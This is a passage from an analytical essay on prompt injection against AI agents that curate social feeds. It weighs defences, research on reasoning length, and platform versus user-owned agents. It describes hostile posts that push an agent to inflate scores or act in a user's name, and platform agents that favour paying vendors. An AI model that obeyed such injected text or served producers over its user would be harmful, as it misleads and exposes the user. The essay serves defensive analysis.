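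A panel like this is reliable only about what the code can calculate. It can show that the model gave a post a score of 10, but not whether the post deserved it. If the model wrote the explanation, the text that distorted the score could distort the explanation too, as happened in SIREN.

Citations have a similar weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered making their product recommender cite a review for every advantage and drawback. They point out that the user would have to check the citations, which might not explain why the system passed over another product. A panel attached to posts in a feed also can't help with a post the filter removed, and few people would search the rejected items every morning.

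### What researchers have tested on recommenders

Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of system.

| Design | Tested on | Evidence for recommenders under injection |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL and related designs | Agents that use tools or operate a computer | None; they protect actions |
| Map-reduce patterns | Analysis on paper, including a product recommender | Inferred |
| Separate scores with fixed weights | Not tested as a defence in these works | Follows from the arithmetic |
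| RobustRAG | Question answering and biographies | Inferred |
| Source labels | Research agents that compare options | Inferred from a similar task |
| Limits on fake ratings and identities | Recommenders | Tested, but against fake users rather than injected text |
| Explanation panels | In use on MySky | AT Protocol reports no injection test |

Shehmir and Kashef (2026) come closest to a direct test with RoLLMRec, a design that combines prompt filtering, retrieved facts, trust-based scoring and an auditing loop. They evaluated it on Yelp reviews, films and Amazon books. Under what they call a 10% prompt-injection attack, its *hit rate*, the share of cases in which the top ten contained an item the user had chosen, stayed above 0.63. They report 15–25% greater resilience overall.

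The hit rate measures whether users received suitable items, so it can stay high even when an attack succeeds. When Zhang and colleagues edited product titles, for instance, the products gained exposure while the recommender's overall quality score hardly changed. A test of bounded scoring would therefore also need to record the rank of the attacker's item, first with one hostile item and then with many.

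## Does the risk count against agents that curate for users?

The case against curating agents rests on three premises. No current language model is immune to prompt injection. A curating agent has to read text written by people who want to influence it. Its user relies on its choices and can't check what it hid. If all three hold, the woman's agent may serve the building company better than it serves her.

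Lazar and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal and accept most of it. They add that an agent people trust could be a powerful means of manipulating them, and that separate agents are harder to police than one platform. But they judge the threat "not clearly worse than today's status quo", and they point to security research, limits on what agents can do, policy, and extra computation while the model runs as possible ways to reduce it.

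### How far the premises hold

The first premise is sound. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). But a model that follows injected instructions once in a thousand attempts would produce very different digests from one that follows them every time, even though neither is immune.

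The second premise is true of any agent that ranks posts by reading them.

The third claim is too strong. Suppose the agent rejects 290 of the woman's 300 candidates each day, and ordinary code picks five of the rejected posts at random and adds them to the bottom of her digest. If the agent wrongly hides ten posts a day, she will see one of them about every six days. If it wrongly hides one road closure notice, her chance of seeing it is under 2%. So she could discover that her filter is generally bad, but she would probably miss an attack on one item.

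Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that the agent *may* serve producers better. The same is true of any feed that producers can influence, so the strength of the objection depends on how often attacks succeed, how much they harm the user, and what she would use instead.

### The four reasons for tolerating the risk

Security research has made progress, and in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 only one injection attempt in a thousand succeeded. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. Most of this research also concerns commands rather than false claims.

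Limits on what an agent can do are the best supported of the four reasons, but these limits usually apply to actions. In Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls in addition to its injection probes, so an attack has to get past both. The classifier would not stop an injection from forcing a score of 10 for the puff piece. Separate scores with a fixed weight would limit that damage, but only if a developer builds them in.

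Policy helps platforms more than personal agents, since a ban on hidden text needs an enforcer with some power over the author.

Extra computation has the most direct experimental support. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* is cited by Lazar and colleagues, let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. The models had no training against the attacks. In one task, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained both the answer and several injected instructions to output a particular word instead. Longer reasoning made attacks less successful on this task and others with a clear right answer, in many cases reducing the success rate to near zero.

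The results were worse when the rules were unclear. Human judges often disagreed about whether replies to requests for help with misconduct revealed too much. Attackers kept finding wordings that worked on these requests, however long the model reasoned.

Ranking has features of both kinds of task. An instruction in an article to output 10 is clearly illegitimate, and a model that reasons for longer might well ignore it. But "fit with the woman's request" has no single correct score, and a model can't determine whether a building won a prize by reasoning for longer. Zaremba and colleagues didn't test false claims, because their attacker only added instructions to the page.

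Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on SEP, the test with extra requests planted in the data. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of the planted requests when it could reason for 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. The prompts told the models to follow no other instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues think this is the main reason longer reasoning helped. That instruction may also explain the difference from the results of Su and colleagues, who tested some of the same model family and found that reasoning made several models worse.

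Scoring a feed of 300 posts with 16,000 tokens of reasoning each would take 4.8 million tokens every morning, compared with 30,000 at 100 tokens each. A developer could instead keep the long reasoning for the 20 posts that score highest on a quick first pass, which would take 320,000 tokens. This is sensible because a hostile post that fooled the first pass would be among those 20.

Longer reasoning also has a risk. Wu and colleagues checked whether the models' reasoning contained the answer to the planted request, even if the final reply didn't. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning didn't contain that answer fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. This is harmless if the model can only return a score, but many newer models call tools while they reason. Wu and colleagues built a demonstration in which an attacker exploits this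 before the model gives its final answer. An agent that browses the web for the woman could have the same weakness.

### What she would use instead

Most people get their posts from feeds ranked by engagement, and producers game those too. X checks for posts that fish for replies, presumably because people write them. Lazar and colleagues list coordinated fake accounts and content farms, which mass-produce pages to rank well in searches, among the existing problems of online communication. Injection may take less effort, since it needs only a few sentences instead of a network of fake accounts. But a feed trained on clicks can serve users badly even without an attacker, as Epstein's team found on X.

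If a platform ranks posts with a language model, that model reads the same hostile text as a personal agent would. If the platform also keeps its engagement signals, producers can try both injecting prompts and gaming those signals.

A purely chronological feed has no model to inject. It shows the woman posts and reposts from the accounts she follows, newest first. The building company can't reach her unless she follows it or someone she follows reposts its article. If it posts every hour to stay near the top, she can unfollow it.

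Lazar and colleagues object that a chronological feed leaves all the work of finding and sorting posts to the reader. If she follows 200 accounts that each post three times a day, and spends ten seconds on each post, she needs 100 minutes a day. Recent posts also push down slightly older ones that matter more, which makes conversation across time zones harder. She would probably never see the excellent post about the bus lane from a resident she has never heard of. For someone who follows thirty accounts and wants to see only their posts, a chronological feed is probably the better choice.

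A simple calculation shows how much injection an agent could suffer and still be worth using. Suppose an engagement feed gives the woman ten posts a day, five of which she is glad to have read, and her agent gives her eight good ones out of ten when nobody interferes. Suppose also that a successful injection ruins the entire digest, and that this happens on a share q of days. The agent is still better on average if

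8(1 − q) > 5

so it can fail on up to 37.5% of days. If the design limits an injection to a single place, she still gets at least seven good posts on a bad day. These figures are invented, and the gap between five and eight matters a great deal. If the agent gave her only 5.2 good posts, total failure on 4% of days would wipe out its advantage.

The calculation covers only the quality of what she reads. A malicious post might also make an agent logged in to her accounts message her friends or send out a profile of her health worries, which a post can't make an engagement feed do. One such incident could outweigh years of better digests. The risk is therefore a weak objection to an agent that only scores posts, but a strong one to an agent that can act in her name. Lazar and colleagues' "not clearly worse" is plausible for agents that only score posts, but they don't establish it for agents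 that can act.

### Defence by a platform or by the user's own agent

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that it matters whom an agent works for. A *platform agent* belongs to a company that stands between users and sellers or advertisers, and serves that company's interests. An *agent advocate* acts only for its user, and might run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build advocates but expect platform agents to come first, because platforms already have the users, the data and large investments to recover.

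Platforms have better defences. If 500 accounts post the same hidden sentence, the platform can see all 500, while the woman's agent may encounter only one. The platform also knows how old each account is and can close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues accept that central control makes it easier to govern what users do, and that platforms' security practices may be one reason to prefer platform agents.

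However, the platform's interests overlap only partly with hers. It has good reason to stop the building company from using prompt injection to reach the top of her digest, because it could sell the company that place. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to favour the platform's own products and those of vendors that buy advertisements or share revenue. If the company buys the place, the woman still gets the puff piece. A platform agent may therefore serve producers better than its user even when nobody has attacked it.

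An advocate doesn't have that conflict of interest, but a hostile page can still steer it. Kapoor and colleagues admit that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved", that companies building advocates would face the same temptations as platforms, and that earlier attempts to decentralise digital technology have often failed.

They propose new institutions to make up for the missing central control. Credentials would identify each agent and the person or company responsible for it. *Clearinghouses*, modelled on online payment systems, would secure transactions between agents, keep agents from injecting prompts into one another, and offer a remedy when something goes wrong. A clearinghouse would help if the woman's agent bought a ticket from a bus company's agent, but not when her agent reads the building company's blog, because reading a page isn't a transaction and wouldn't pass through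 the clearinghouse.

A related service might fill that gap by collecting hostile text that many agents have flagged and warning other agents about it. This would give personal agents some of a platform's wide view without letting the platform choose what people read. Platforms and personal agents can also divide the work. A social network could remove fake accounts and mass-produced posts, and the user's own agent could rank what remains.

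### One model for millions, or many small ones

Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and affect every agent that summarises it. If agents were built on many different models, one email would be less likely to affect them all, but small developers may be less able to protect theirs.

Suppose a hostile article reaches a million readers. In one case, a single well-defended model serves all of them, and the article has a 1% chance of fooling it. In the other, a hundred less well-defended agents serve 10,000 readers each, and the article has a 3% chance of fooling each agent. In the last row of the table, the hundred agents run on four models, and the article fools either all or none of the agents on a given model.

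| Arrangement | Chance that anyone is misled | Average number misled when it happens | Average over all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong model | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 weaker, independent agents | 95% | 31,500 | 30,000 |
| 100 agents on four weaker models | 11% | 260,000 | 30,000 |

The strong shared model misleads the fewest people on average. That matters most when each reader's loss is separate, as with a poor choice of restaurant. But if the article concerns a vote on the bus lane, misleading everyone on the same morning could change the result, while misleading 3% of readers probably wouldn't. The last row combines both problems, a high average and occasional very large failures. It may also best describe a market in which many small companies build on the same few models.

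The more easily attacks carry over between models, the less independent the agents are. Gray Swan chose its benchmark attacks because they carried over, but Anthropic notes that models targeted in the contests usually do worse on the benchmark than other models, because contestants tailored their attacks to the targets. Using a variety of models therefore gives some protection. It may protect small agents less, since in SIREN the edits that worked on the stronger Claude model carried over to the weaker one better than the reverse.

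Even when readers share one model, its input differs for each of them because it includes their request and profile. An article that scores 10 for the woman might score 4 for someone who asked for football news. An injected command that works for any request would remove the protection this variation provides.

A small agent isn't necessarily vulnerable to injection. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation at run time adds more protection to models that are already robust, and that differences in model size didn't explain the pattern. Even light additional training on attacked data increased this benefit. Longer reasoning could therefore help a small model trained to resist injection, but might do little for an untrained one. But Lazar warned in 2024 that developers could easily fine-tune away the safety training of even the most capable models. A small company that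 adapts an open model to its users might therefore weaken the model's resistance to injection without noticing.

A shared model is easier to maintain than many separate agents. When its developer finds a new attack and fixes the weakness, a million readers benefit at once. If those readers used agents from a hundred small developers, each developer would have to learn of the attack and update their own agent, and some may have stopped maintaining theirs.
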